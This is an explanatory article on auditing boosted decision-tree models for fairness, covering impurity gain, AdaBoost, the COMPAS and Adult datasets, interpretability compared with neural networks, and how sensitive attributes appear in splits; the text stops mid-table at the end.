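# Inspecting Decision-Tree Weak Learners to Audit a Model's Fairness

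## Decision trees, boosting and the questions a fairness audit asks

A decision tree sends each case through a sequence of tests on its features until the case reaches an output. Boosting builds an accurate model by combining many simple ones, called weak learners. Small decision trees are among the most common weak learners, and a person can read one in about a minute. One way to audit a boosted model for fairness may therefore be to print its trees and read their tests to see whether and how the model depends on a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which auditors look for unequal treatment or outcomes.

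How much an auditor can learn this way depends a good deal on how the learning algorithm chose those tests and on what the auditor wants to know.

### How a tree grows

A tree fitted to an invented set of 100 past loans, half of them repaid, might look like this:

```
owns a home?   (root)
   yes -> approve                     40 borrowers, 32 repaid
   no  -> income above 40,000?
             yes -> approve           20 borrowers, 12 repaid
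             no  -> refuse            40 borrowers,  6 repaid
```

Each test is called a split. The split on home ownership is the root, and every applicant passes through it. The income split applies only to the 60 people who don't own a home. The three end points are called leaves, and each leaf gives the answer that fits most of the past borrowers who reached it. A tree's depth is the largest number of splits on any path from the root to a leaf, counting the root, so this tree has depth two. A tree with only one split is called a stump.

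An algorithm picks the splits one at a time. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant*, describe the procedure that the classic tree-learning programs (ID3, C4.5 and CART) have in common. It needs an impurity function *G*(*p*), which measures how mixed the outcomes are in a group where a share *p* has the positive outcome. Impurity is 0 when everyone in the group has the same outcome and 1 when the group divides evenly. CART uses Gini impurity, which on this scale is *G*(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*). The impurity gain of a split is the drop it brings about:

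$$\text{gain} = G(p) - w_0\,G(p_0) - w_1\,G(p_1)$$

Here *p* is the share of repaid loans before the split, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the shares on its two sides, and *w*₀ and *w*₁ are the fractions of cases that go to each side.

In the loan example the starting impurity is 1. Home owners repaid 80% of the time (impurity 0.64) and the others 30% of the time (impurity 0.84), so the weighted average after the split is 0.76 and the gain is 0.24. Suppose the lender also recorded whether each borrower had held a job for over two years, and this splits the loans into equal halves with repayment rates of 60% and 40%. That gain is 0.04, so the algorithm splits on home ownership at the root. It next tries every allowed split at every leaf, multiplies each gain by the share of cases that reach the leaf, and keeps the split with the largest weighted gain. The income split cuts impurity among non-owners by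 0.18, and since 60% of cases reach that leaf, its weighted gain is about 0.11.

This is greedy learning, in which the algorithm takes the best single step at each point and never revises it. The finished tree does not record the runner-up at any step, however close it came.

### Adding trees up

A boosted model is a weighted sum:

$$F(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\, h_t(x)$$

Each *h*ₜ is a weak learner, here a small tree that outputs +1 for "will repay" or −1 for "will default". Its leverage, αₜ, is its weight in the sum. The sign of *F*(*x*) gives the decision. A weak learner needs only to beat chance. Boosting gets its strength from fitting the learners in sequence, with each new one fitted mainly to the examples the earlier ones got wrong.

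AdaBoost, the best-known version, shows how. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi (2019), in *AdaFair*, build on it and set out its steps. All 100 borrowers begin with equal weight. The algorithm fits a weak learner, say the stump on home ownership, which predicts that owners repay and everyone else defaults. That stump gets 26 borrowers wrong: 8 owners who defaulted and 18 non-owners who repaid. From the error rate of 0.26 the algorithm computes the leverage,

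$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-0.26}{0.26} \approx 0.52$$

A stump with an error of 0.5, no better than a coin flip, would get a leverage of 0. The algorithm then raises the weights of the 26 misjudged borrowers and lowers the others until the misjudged and correctly judged groups each carry half the total. Each misjudged borrower now counts almost three times as much as a correctly judged one. The first stump would have an error of 0.5 on these new weights, so the next tree will usually have a different test at its root. Gradient boosting, which the popular program XGBoost uses, builds a sum of the same form by fitting each new tree to the error left by the trees before it.

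A boosted model may add up many trees, but someone can print each one. Raff, Sylvester and Mills (2018) noted in *Fair Forests* that this is valuable for fairness because people can double-check that the model makes reasonable judgments. They treated this as a side benefit, and their method instead changes how a tree grows by subtracting each split's gain on the sensitive attribute from its gain on the outcome. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi offered the intuition that fairness is easier to tackle in simple sub-models than in one complex model, but they then reweighted the training cases rather than reading the learners.

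Soen, Husain and Nock (2020) state the idea most directly, in *Data Preprocessing to Mitigate Bias with Boosted Fair Mollifiers*. Their algorithm, fair boosted density estimation, uses weak learners to move a deliberately balanced distribution back towards the real data. When those learners are decision trees, they propose inspecting the trees for "clues" to the source of unfairness. They kept that word in the 2023 version, *Fair Densities via Boosting the Sufficient Statistics of Exponential Families*.

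### Four audit questions

An auditor who opens a model may want to know any of four things, and the answers can come apart.

A fairness audit can check whether the model uses the sensitive attribute directly, meaning that the attribute is an input and can change the output. In a tree, direct use would appear as a split on race or sex.

An auditor checks whether the model uses a proxy, which is a feature or an intermediate computation inside the model that is strongly associated with the sensitive attribute. Raff and colleagues stress that deleting the race column does not remove the information, because other columns still carry it. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi cite an Amazon Prime algorithm that chose which parts of a city would get an advanced service. It passed over mostly Black neighbourhoods, although race was not among its features. Spotting a proxy takes more than reading a feature's name,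 and researchers have built methods to detect proxies.

To find out whether outcomes differ between groups, the auditor has to count the decisions for each one. The answers to the other two questions do not settle this, because a model that takes sex as an input can still approve men and women at equal rates, and a model without that input can approve men twice as often as women.

One question in a fairness audit is whether a difference between groups is justified. In the invented loan book, home ownership is correlated with repayment. Suppose one racial group owns fewer homes because banks once refused its members mortgages. A lender may call the root split sound business and a critic may call it inherited discrimination, and they can still agree on every number in the tree. Their disagreement is about what lenders owe applicants and what the law requires.

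### COMPAS and three ways to measure a gap

The best-known dispute over unequal outcomes concerns COMPAS, a risk score from 1 to 10 that the company Northpointe (now Equivant) developed to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested it on defendants in Broward County, Florida, and released the data. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the county sheriff's office provided scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept the 11,757 people scored at the pretrial stage and matched their scores to criminal records. Its file for studying new arrests within two years covers 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

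Those counts are enough to calculate three common measures. Soen and colleagues express each as a ratio of the smaller value to the larger, so 1 means equality. Here *s* and *s*′ are groups, *Y* is what actually happened and *Ŷ* is the model's output, with 1 as the favourable value for both *Y* and *Ŷ*. For COMPAS, *Ŷ* = 1 means a low score (1 to 4), and *Y* = 1 means two years without a new arrest.

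The statistical rate compares how often each group gets the favourable output:

$$\mathrm{SR} = \min_{s,s'} \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid s)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid s')}$$

About 41% of Black defendants and 65% of white defendants had low scores, which gives 0.63.

The representation rate looks only at who is in the data:

$$\mathrm{RR} = \min_{s,s'} \frac{P(s)}{P(s')}$$

With 2,454 white and 3,696 Black defendants it comes to 0.66, whatever scores they received.

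Equal opportunity compares groups only among the people for whom the favourable output would have been correct:

$$\mathrm{EO} = \min_{s,s'} \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, s)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, s')}$$

Among defendants with no new arrest, 55% of Black defendants and 77% of white defendants had low scores, a ratio of 0.72.

One can also compute a statistical rate on the recorded outcomes, using *Y* in place of *Ŷ*, but the result depends on which label counts as favourable. Soen and colleagues give 0.747 for COMPAS by race, which appears to be a ratio of rates of re-arrest, the unfavourable outcome. On ProPublica's two-year counts, the ratio is 0.77 for re-arrest and 0.80 for no re-arrest. The choice of label makes a small difference here, but it can make a large one when the event is rare.

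ProPublica concluded that the score was biased because, among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants had medium or high scores, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe defended the score on other measures. ProPublica's own tables support that defense, since a medium or high score was followed by a new arrest at similar rates, 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Theorists have since proved that several popular fairness criteria cannot all hold at once when the groups' underlying rates differ. The dispute was therefore largely about which gap matters.

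*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that when ProPublica could not follow people for two years, it dropped only those with no new arrest. The two-year file therefore includes 998 too many repeat offenders, which raises its re-arrest rate from about 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error does not change the equal opportunity figure of 0.72, which is calculated only from people without a new arrest, but the other two ratios might change.

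Bao, Zhou and colleagues raise a deeper objection in *It's COMPASlicated*, which is that an arrest is not the same as an offence. Police patrol some places more heavily than others, so the error in the recorded outcome varies with race. Past arrests, an obvious feature for any tree to split on, have the same problem. The race labels are also unreliable because officers often assign them inconsistently. Bao and colleagues conclude that such data make a poor benchmark for fairness methods, which seems right for claims about real courts.

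Most researchers who "use COMPAS" train their own model on ProPublica's dataset to predict re-arrest, rather than studying Northpointe's score. A tree fitted this way is evidence about the dataset and the new model, not about how Northpointe's commercial product works.

### Adult

The other widely used dataset is Adult, sometimes called Census Income. It has 48,842 rows, one per person, and 14 attributes, including age, sex and race. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Its documentation gives the source only as a "1994 Census database". In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced it to that year's Current Population Survey by matching its columns against the original records. They counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used it.

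Soen and colleagues report a raw representation rate by sex of 0.496, or about two men for every woman. The raw statistical rate is 0.360, meaning women exceed the income threshold at a little over a third of the men's rate.

Part of that gap comes from setting the threshold at 50,000 dollars. In 1994 that income was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model can therefore be right about most women in the data by predicting that they all earn less. Ding and colleagues found that a standard logistic regression reached 85% accuracy overall and 92.7% on women, which is odd because fairness research usually worries about models doing worse on disadvantaged groups. They then rebuilt the data with actual incomes and varied the threshold from 6,000 to 70,000 dollars. The fairness gaps of a boosted tree model and the accuracy lost by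 closing them both changed substantially with the threshold.

Despite this, Adult and COMPAS remain in common use. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found Adult in 48 studies and COMPAS in 30, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) bases its experiments on an XGBoost model for each. Using familiar datasets makes methods easy to compare, but the comparisons may not hold on other data. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) ran seven fairness methods on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, and no method consistently performed best. The results of all seven depended partly on how well the remaining features predict the sensitive attribute. When those features predict it well, a tree can split on many proxies for that attribute.

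## Why a shallow tree is easier to inspect than a neural network

Suppose an auditor receives two income models fitted to the Adult data. One is a decision tree of depth three, and the other is a small neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of simple arithmetic units. The auditor wants to know whether changing only the entry for sex would flip the prediction for any possible person.

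### Counting what there is to read

A tree of depth three has at most seven splits and eight leaves, so an auditor can read the feature name at each split. If sex is not among them, the sex column cannot directly change any output, because only the tests determine which leaf a person reaches. Other columns may still act as proxies for sex.

If one of the seven splits uses sex, the auditor also has to look at the leaves. A sex split just above two leaves affects the prediction only if those leaves predict different outcomes. A greedy learner can keep a split that separates a group with 10% high earners from one with 30%, even though both leaves predict a low income. If the sex split is the root, each side has up to four leaves, so the auditor compares up to 16 pairs, looking for two leaves that predict different outcomes and whose other conditions one person could meet.

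A shallow tree is quick to inspect because each split tests a named column of the table and each person follows one path. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes how to rewrite every path as an if-then rule. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) explains that a tree divides the possible cases into regions that do not overlap, so there is no need for a vote among rules. The tree's depth here also limits each explanation to at most three conditions. Its eight short rules provide what Guidotti and colleagues call local interpretability (understanding why a model gave one particular answer) and global interpretability (following its whole logic to every possible outcome).

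The network in this example has two hidden layers of 20 units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. It passes on the total if that is positive and passes on zero otherwise, which makes it a "ReLU" unit. If each of Adult's 14 attributes enters as a single number, the weights and constants come to

$$(14\times 20+20)+(20\times 20+20)+(20+1)=741$$

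In practice a category such as occupation usually gets a separate input for each possible value. With 100 inputs the count rises to 2,461.

If all twenty weights leading out of the sex input are exactly zero, sex has no effect, but ordinary training almost never produces that. Nonzero weights don't prove an effect. The units they lead to might stay at zero for every possible person, two effects might cancel in the next layer, or the change in the final total might always be too small to move anyone across the threshold. To rule out an effect, the auditor would have to work out which units can be on together. Forty units have 2⁴⁰ on-off patterns, or about 1.1 trillion. Many of those patterns can never occur, but nobody can tell which ones by looking at the weights.

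A much easier test is to change sex in every row of Adult and run the network again, which takes a computer seconds. If any prediction changes, the network uses sex, and the test works equally well on a tree. If no prediction changes, the result covers only those rows, and changing sex could still change the prediction for someone with an unusual combination of features. The tree's main advantage here is that an auditor can prove when its predictions don't depend on sex.

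### The comparison in complexity theory

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves theorems that make this kind of comparison. It defines one class of models as more interpretable than another, for a given question, if answering that question for the first class is in a strictly easier category of computational problem. The models it covers have only yes-or-no features and answers. The table shows the results for four questions about a single case.

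| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required: can changing at most *k* features flip the answer? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Check sufficient reason: do these particular values settle the answer, whatever the others are? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason: do *k* or fewer of this case's values settle the answer? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
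| Count completions: with some features fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Theorists believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than these, and #P-complete counting problems are harder still.

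The loan tree from the previous section shows why the minimum change is easy to find in a tree. In this example, "income above 40,000" is a yes-or-no feature, and the applicant owns no home, earns 30,000 and is refused. The algorithm starts at the leaves and works upwards, recording at each point the fewest changes that lead to an approval. An approving leaf scores 0 and a refusing leaf scores infinity. At the income split, the applicant needs one change to reach an approving leaf, so that split scores 1. At the root, the applicant can get approved with one change, either by staying a non-owner and raising their income above 40,000 or by becoming an owner, so the answer is 1. The algorithm visits each split once. For networks, Barceló and colleagues show that a graph problem already known to be NP-complete can be rewritten as this same question.

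Counting is easy in a tree because the leaves don't overlap, so the algorithm can add up their sizes. In the loan tree, three of the four combinations of home ownership and income lead to approval. An auditor could count the approved combinations for each sex and compare them. But this treats every combination of the other features as equally likely, so the result is not the approval rate of any real group.

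The tests on a person's path always determine the tree's answer, but a smaller set may be enough. In the loan tree, an income above 40,000 is enough for approval, although a non-owner's path also includes the test on home ownership. Finding the smallest such set, the minimum sufficient reason, can take exponentially long in a large tree. It is quick in a tree of depth three, which has at most seven splits and therefore at most seven features, with only 128 subsets to check.

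Linear models do better than trees on this question and worse on counting, and Barceló and colleagues do not rank either above the other overall. That seems right for auditing too. Someone who cared only about the direct use of sex could read its single weight in a linear model, which is even quicker than reading a tree's seven splits.

These questions all concern one case at a time, and Barceló and colleagues leave questions about a whole model to later work. One of their lemmas is nevertheless enough to classify the auditor's question about sex. They prove that a ReLU network can reproduce any logical formula. Take a formula φ that doesn't mention sex, and build a network that outputs 1 exactly when φ is true and the sex input is 1:

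$$M(x,s)=\varphi(x)\wedge s$$

If some *x* makes φ true, changing the person's sex, *s*, changes the output for that *x*. If no *x* does, the output is always 0 and sex never matters. Deciding whether sex matters is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a formula can be true, which is NP-complete. For a tree with *L* leaves, comparing at most *L*² pairs of leaves is enough to decide whether sex matters.

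Using a shallow network does not avoid the problem, since the hardness results already hold for a small, fixed number of layers. Barceló and colleagues did find a difference in difficulty between shallow and deep networks, using finer tools and an extra assumption from complexity theory. Under that assumption, the minimum-change question for networks with limited numerical precision is easier with 6 layers than with 36.

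All of this concerns the worst case. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) disputes the widespread belief that NP-hard problems are hopeless in practice. The simplex algorithm for linear programming can take exponential time but rarely does, and programs that solve logical formulas have improved enormously over two decades. An auditor could give such a solver the network's weights and have it search for a person whose prediction would change if their sex were changed. If there is no such person, the solver can prove it. This is probably feasible for a small network, such as one with 40 hidden units, although the theorems show that the difficulty can grow much faster for networks than for trees.

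### How well people read trees

Most definitions of interpretability tie it to human understanding, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational complexity is the right measure of it. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested people directly in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,000 participants online and gave them a decision tree, a logistic regression (a kind of linear model) and a neural network with only three units in a layer. For each model, participants calculated the output for a given input, then said what the output would be if one input value changed. The second task is close to asking whether a different entry for sex would alter a prediction.

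Slack and colleagues analysed answers from the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried to answer correctly. Of these, 594 (64%) got both tasks right for the tree, 425 (46%) for the logistic regression and 337 (36%) for the network. Guessing would give about 25%. On the changed input alone, 499 people were right about the network, which is not significantly better than guessing. Some participants spent more than half an hour on the network.

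The comparison probably overstates the tree's advantage for a professional auditor. Participants saw the tree as a diagram and the other models as worksheets of sums, which an auditor would leave to a computer. On the other hand, the features had names like *a* and *b*, so participants couldn't use knowledge of the subject, as a reader of a real loan model could.

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, studied trees alone in more detail. They gave a 98-question survey to 69 students, data-mining experts and other computing specialists. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds. Respondents were correct 97.6% of the time when classifying an animal, 96.0% when checking a statement against the tree, and 87.7% when identifying which attributes would need to change to put an animal in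 a different class. The hardest task was finding a property that was unusual for a class, such as being flightless for a bird, which respondents did correctly 72.8% of the time.

That last task is the most like an audit, because the reader has to search the tree without knowing which path matters. It was also the task where training made a large difference. Experts answered correctly 89% of the time and students 64%, although all the students had taken at least an introductory data-mining course.

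Respondents slowed down most when the leaf they needed was far from the root. Extra leaves also slowed answers to the harder questions but had a limited effect on accuracy. When respondents rated whole trees, their ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, compared with 0.57 with depth. An auditor who wants a readable model should therefore limit the leaves as well as the depth.

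A tree diagram may not be the best format for inspecting a tree. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) tested business students who had no experience of any of the three formats. The students classified cases, checked statements and judged whether two models were equivalent. They did best with tables, and larger models led to less accurate and less confident answers. Each case matched exactly one row in these tables, so an auditor can turn a tree's leaves into such a table without losing information.

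More recent experiments also suggest that people can use simple rules when they can see them. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants predicted a model's outputs on data about mushrooms and wine. When shown a decision tree, they were right 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine, compared with 63.9% for both without it. Showing feature weights produced no significant gain. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants read simplified models for loans and fraud, and 92–100% of their answers about how a stated condition affected the prediction were correct. Finance and risk professionals tended to prefer a different format from AI researchers, so the right format depends partly on who will do the audit.

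People can predict a model's outputs without fully understanding it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw explanations that highlighted the parts of a data series behind a simulated AI's decisions. Some predicted the decisions accurately but described the rule incorrectly. That experiment didn't use trees, but most of the tree studies also rely heavily on prediction, whereas an auditor has to be able to state the rule.

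No study here finds a tree size at which comprehension suddenly collapses. In trees of up to 11 leaves, people followed a single path almost without error but got more than a quarter of the discovery questions wrong. Slack and colleagues found that accuracy on trees fell steadily as the number of elementary operations rose. In their example, a leaf at depth 5 took 17 operations and one at depth 10 took 32. They suggest that people struggle beyond about 100 operations, but that figure comes from their largest networks and may not apply to trees. Piltaver and colleagues warn against extending their results to large trees, but a tree with eight leaves is well within the range they tested.

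### Testing a network instead of reading it

An auditor does not have to read a network's weights to learn something about it. Attribution methods score how much each feature contributed to a particular prediction. The best-known is SHAP, which takes its formula from game theory. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when the features in a set *S* keep this person's values and the others vary. With *n* features, the score of feature *i* is

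$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Each bracket is the change in the average output when feature *i* is also fixed, and the fractions average these changes over all possible orders of fixing the features.

A score for sex that is far from zero is a useful warning. A score of zero, however, does not prove that sex is irrelevant. Marques-Silva gives an example with three features and a case whose output is ½. With features 2 and 3 fixed, the average over the values of feature 1 is ¼, so changing feature 1 alone must be able to change the output. Yet the score for feature 1 is

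$$\tfrac13\left(-\tfrac5{16}\right)+\tfrac16\left(-\tfrac18\right)+\tfrac16\left(\tfrac14\right)+\tfrac13\left(\tfrac14\right)=0$$

The positive and negative terms cancel exactly. Marques-Silva favours explanations with a logical guarantee instead. One kind is the contrastive explanation, a smallest set of features that can change the output while all the others stay fixed. If sex alone is such a set for a person, the model uses sex directly for that person.

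Researchers can probe a neural network by training a small classifier to predict sex from the values of its hidden units. If the classifier succeeds, those units carry information about sex, possibly as a proxy the network has computed from other columns. To find out whether that information affects decisions, the researchers must then alter the hidden values and see whether the outputs change.

*Pando* (2026) trains language models to make decisions according to a hidden decision tree of depth up to four, using fields like the columns of a table. With the model's own explanations missing or misleading, it then tests whether interpretability methods can find the fields that matter. The researchers know exactly which fields each tree uses, so they can check the results. They do not claim that the language models store their rules as trees.

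In *How to train your model organism* (2026), AI agents try to recover decision rules that researchers have planted in models. The agents do better when the rule is simpler, but depth was an incomplete measure of simplicity. A better measure was how accurately a rule using just one field could reproduce the decisions. Depth is also an incomplete measure of how easy a tree is to read. A tree of depth three can be much easier to understand if its root split determines nearly all the decisions than if all seven splits matter.

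These methods make it reasonable to audit a network for its use of sex, and they are likely to keep improving. A tree may have little advantage left for finding a dependence that affects many people. Its remaining advantage on tabular data is that the auditor can see the complete rule without first choosing an attribute to test or trusting a probe, an attribution score or a solver. A lawyer or a rejected applicant with the same printout could check the auditor's reading.

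This advantage depends on columns that mean something to the reader. Piltaver and colleagues' respondents found trees with meaningful names clearly easier to understand than the same trees with meaningless ones, and an auditor would learn very little from a split on "feature 37". The tree must also stay small, which can reduce accuracy. *Literati* (2026) reduces the number of leaves by allowing more complicated tests than a single threshold, but each split then takes more effort to read. On the Rice dataset, its 20-leaf tree matched the training accuracy of a 40-leaf tree. Adding many trees or rules together also reduces the advantage, since *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) found that tracing a prediction through a collection of readable rules can be a heavy burden.

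With a single shallow tree, an auditor can do more than read the tests. The eight leaves divide people into eight groups, and if the data record sex or race, the auditor can count how many people of each sex or race fall into each group.

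## What the root and the splits below it say about a sensitive attribute

A greedy learner chooses each split by its impurity gain, which an auditor with the training data can recompute. The position of a sensitive attribute in a tree is therefore evidence about the data and the model, but it is easy to misread. A tree can split on the attribute at its root and still approve both groups equally often, or never use the attribute and approve one group four times as often as the other.

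### A large gap in a tree that never names the group

Suppose a lender has records of 500 loan applicants from group A and 500 from group B. Home ownership is 80% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups, homeowners repay 75% of the time and everyone else 45%. The learner can split on home ownership or group membership.

The earlier loan example used Gini impurity on a scale from 0 to 1. The more common version is half as large, and the figures below use it. For a set of cases in which a share *p* repay, Gini impurity and entropy are

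$$G(p)=1-p^2-(1-p)^2=2p(1-p)$$

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With either measure, a split's gain is still the drop in impurity. Here 600 of the 1,000 applicants repay, so the Gini impurity at the start is 0.48. Splitting on home ownership gives sides with repayment rates of 75% and 45%:

$$0.48-\tfrac12(0.375)-\tfrac12(0.495)=0.045$$

Group A contains 400 owners and 100 others, which works out at a repayment rate of 69%. The rate in group B is 51%. Splitting on group membership therefore gains

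$$0.48-\tfrac12(0.4278)-\tfrac12(0.4998)\approx0.016$$

Entropy gives gains of 0.069 for home ownership and 0.025 for group membership, so the order is the same and home ownership becomes the root. The learner then tests group membership within each branch. In both groups, owners repay at 75% and non-owners at 45%, so the gain is zero in both branches and the tree stops growing.

The finished tree approves owners and refuses everyone else. It doesn't split on group, yet it approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a statistical rate of 0.25. The groups' repayment rates are much closer, at 69% and 51%, a ratio of 0.74. The gap widens because each leaf gives everyone in it the same answer, so the tree refuses everyone with a 45% chance of repaying. Among the people who repaid, the tree approves 300 of 345 in group A (87%) and 75 of 255 in group B (29%).

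By contrast, a stump that splits only on group membership would produce equal approval rates, because both groups repay more than half the time and so both leaves predict approval.

### Reading the attribute by its position

If the sensitive attribute is at the root, no other split available to the learner separated the recorded outcomes as well. Every case passes through the root, so the model amounts to two trees, one for each group, and the auditor has to compare them. The two may be the same. For example, if the lender's tree split on group first and then on home ownership in both branches, it would make the same decisions as the tree that splits on ownership alone. A root on race or sex also doesn't prove that the attribute causes the outcome. The attribute may stand in for something missing from the data, or the recorded outcomes may be biased, as arrest records can be. If a split on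 another feature did nearly as well, slightly different data could have put that feature at the root.

Further down, the auditor has to read the attribute as conditional on the branch. Change one thing in the loan book: among non-owners, the 100 people in group A now repay at 65% and the 400 in group B at 40%. Non-owners as a whole still repay at 45%, so home ownership still gains 0.045. Group membership gains 0.034 at the root, which is not enough to displace it. Among owners it gains nothing, but among non-owners it gains 0.02 and becomes the next split:

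```
owns a home?   (root)
   yes -> approve                     500 applicants, 375 repaid
   no  -> in group A?
             yes -> approve           100 applicants,  65 repaid
             no  -> refuse            400 applicants, 160 repaid
```

The auditor can report that the model uses group membership directly for applicants who don't own a home, but not for owners. Changing the recorded group would reverse the decision for all 500 non-owners, so a split at the second level can affect half the applicants. The tree approves everyone in group A and 20% of group B. The root split alone would produce 60 points of that 80-point gap, and the direct use of group membership adds the other 20. If the sensitive attribute appears two levels below the root, the auditor has to state two conditions, for example that it matters among non-owners who earn less than 40,000.

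An attribute that gains nothing at the root can still matter a great deal below it. Suppose these are the repayment counts:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who repaid | 285 of 400 | 90 of 100 |
| Non-owners who repaid | 15 of 100 | 210 of 400 |
| All who repaid | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |

Both groups repay at 60%, so splitting on group at the root gains zero. But group B repays more often than group A among both owners and non-owners. The root again splits on home ownership, with a gain of 0.045. Splitting on group below the root then gains 0.011 among owners and 0.045 among non-owners. Anyone who checked only the root, or fitted only a stump, would miss these group differences.

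A sensitive attribute can be absent from a tree for several reasons, and you can't tell which applies from the printout alone. The learner may never have been given the column. It may have had the column but gained nothing by splitting on it after splitting on another feature, as in the original loan book. A depth limit can also stop growth before the tree splits on the attribute, as it would if the lender allowed only one split in the tree above. Or the lender may have used a learner that penalises splits on the attribute.

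An auditor who has the training data and the sensitive attribute can compute how much splitting each leaf on that attribute would gain. A clearly positive gain means that the groups' recorded outcomes still differ among people whom the tree treats alike. In the original loan book the gain is zero in both leaves, so home ownership accounts for the whole difference in recorded repayment. The auditor still has to ask whether the lender can justify the 60-point gap in approvals.

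### Splits that win by chance

A feature with many values can take a split without being related to the outcome at all. Some learners, including ID3, give every value of a category its own branch. If a column with *k* values has nothing to do with repayment, its average Gini gain among *n* cases is about

$$\frac{2p(1-p)(k-1)}{n}$$

In the loan book, a meaningless column with two values would have an information gain of about 0.0005. One with 100 values, such as the code of the office that handled the application, would have a gain of about 0.048 on average. That is more than the gain from home ownership, so the office code would often become the root. C4.5 reduces the problem by dividing the gain by a measure of how finely the split divides the data, and CART does so by allowing only two-way splits. A column with many possible cut points still has more chances than a yes-or-no column to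 produce a good split by luck.

This matters for postcodes, employers and other detailed categories, which people also often suspect of standing in for race. Recomputing the gain on cases the learner did not use helps to distinguish chance from a real association, because a gain that came from chance mostly disappears on new cases.

Chance also affects gain more in small branches. Multiplying a split's gain by the number of cases and dividing by the impurity before the split gives the chi-squared statistic, a standard test of association. For a two-way split, it averages about 1 when there is no association. The split on group among the 500 non-owners has a gain of 0.02 and an impurity of 0.495, so its statistic is about 20. With the same gain and impurity in a branch of 25 people, the statistic would be about 1. Even this test overstates the evidence for the chosen split, because the learner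 picked it as the best of many candidates.

### A second gain at every split

Impurity gain on the outcome, or label gain for short, shows why the learner chose a split. It does not show how strongly the split separates the groups. Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2010), in *Discrimination aware decision tree learning*, built fairness into the choice of splits. Their method computes a second gain for each split, with the sensitive attribute in place of the label. If *q* is the share of cases belonging to group A, this sensitive gain is

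$$G(q)-w_0\,G(q_0)-w_1\,G(q_1)$$

In the loan book, half the applicants belong to group A, so the impurity before the split is 0.5. Group A makes up 80% of owners and 20% of non-owners, so each side has an impurity of 0.32. Home ownership therefore has a sensitive gain of 0.18, four times its label gain. An auditor needs only the number of people from each group on each side of the split to compute the sensitive gain. This works even if the learner never had the sensitive column, provided the auditor can find out which group each person belongs to for a sample of cases.

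Small sensitive gains deserve attention because the gain grows with the square of the difference between groups. When the groups are equal in size and the split divides the cases in half, the sensitive gain is *d*²/2, where *d* is the difference between the shares of each group that go down a given branch. The 60-point difference in home ownership gives a gain of 0.18, while a 10-point difference gives only 0.005.

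If the sensitive gain is exactly zero at every split, the tree approves both groups at the same rate. Quintanilla and Van Horebeek (2025), in *Local Statistical Parity for the Estimation of Fair Decision Trees*, proved that if each test is independent of the sensitive attribute among the cases that reach it, the whole tree's output is independent of that attribute. At each split, the same share of each group goes each way, so both groups reach every leaf in the same proportions. The converse does not hold, because a split can separate the groups completely without affecting approval rates, as the stump on group membership does when both its leaves approve. In real data the gains are rarely all zero, and small differences can add up along a path.

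The second gain covers only the attribute it is computed for. In *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2013) work through an example in which a tree predicts the incomes of ten invented bank clients. A split on sex leaves a weighted Gini impurity of 0.40 and a split on ethnicity leaves 0.32, so ethnicity is the better split. The ethnicity split puts the native clients, three men and three women, in one branch and the other two men and two women in the other, so its sensitive gain for sex is zero. A learner that guarded only against separating men from women would therefore put ethnicity at the root.

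### Learners that combine the two gains

A fairness-aware learner can use both gains to choose its splits, most simply by subtracting the sensitive gain from the label gain. Suppose the lender also knows which applicants have held a job for over two years. Half of all applicants have, and the share is the same in both groups and among owners and non-owners. These applicants repay at a rate of 72%, compared with 48% for the rest.

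| Split | Label gain | Sensitive gain | Label gain minus sensitive gain | Approval gap if this is the only split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home ownership | 0.045 | 0.180 | −0.135 | 60 points |
| Group membership | 0.016 | 0.500 | −0.484 | none |
| Job for over two years | 0.029 | 0 | 0.029 | none |

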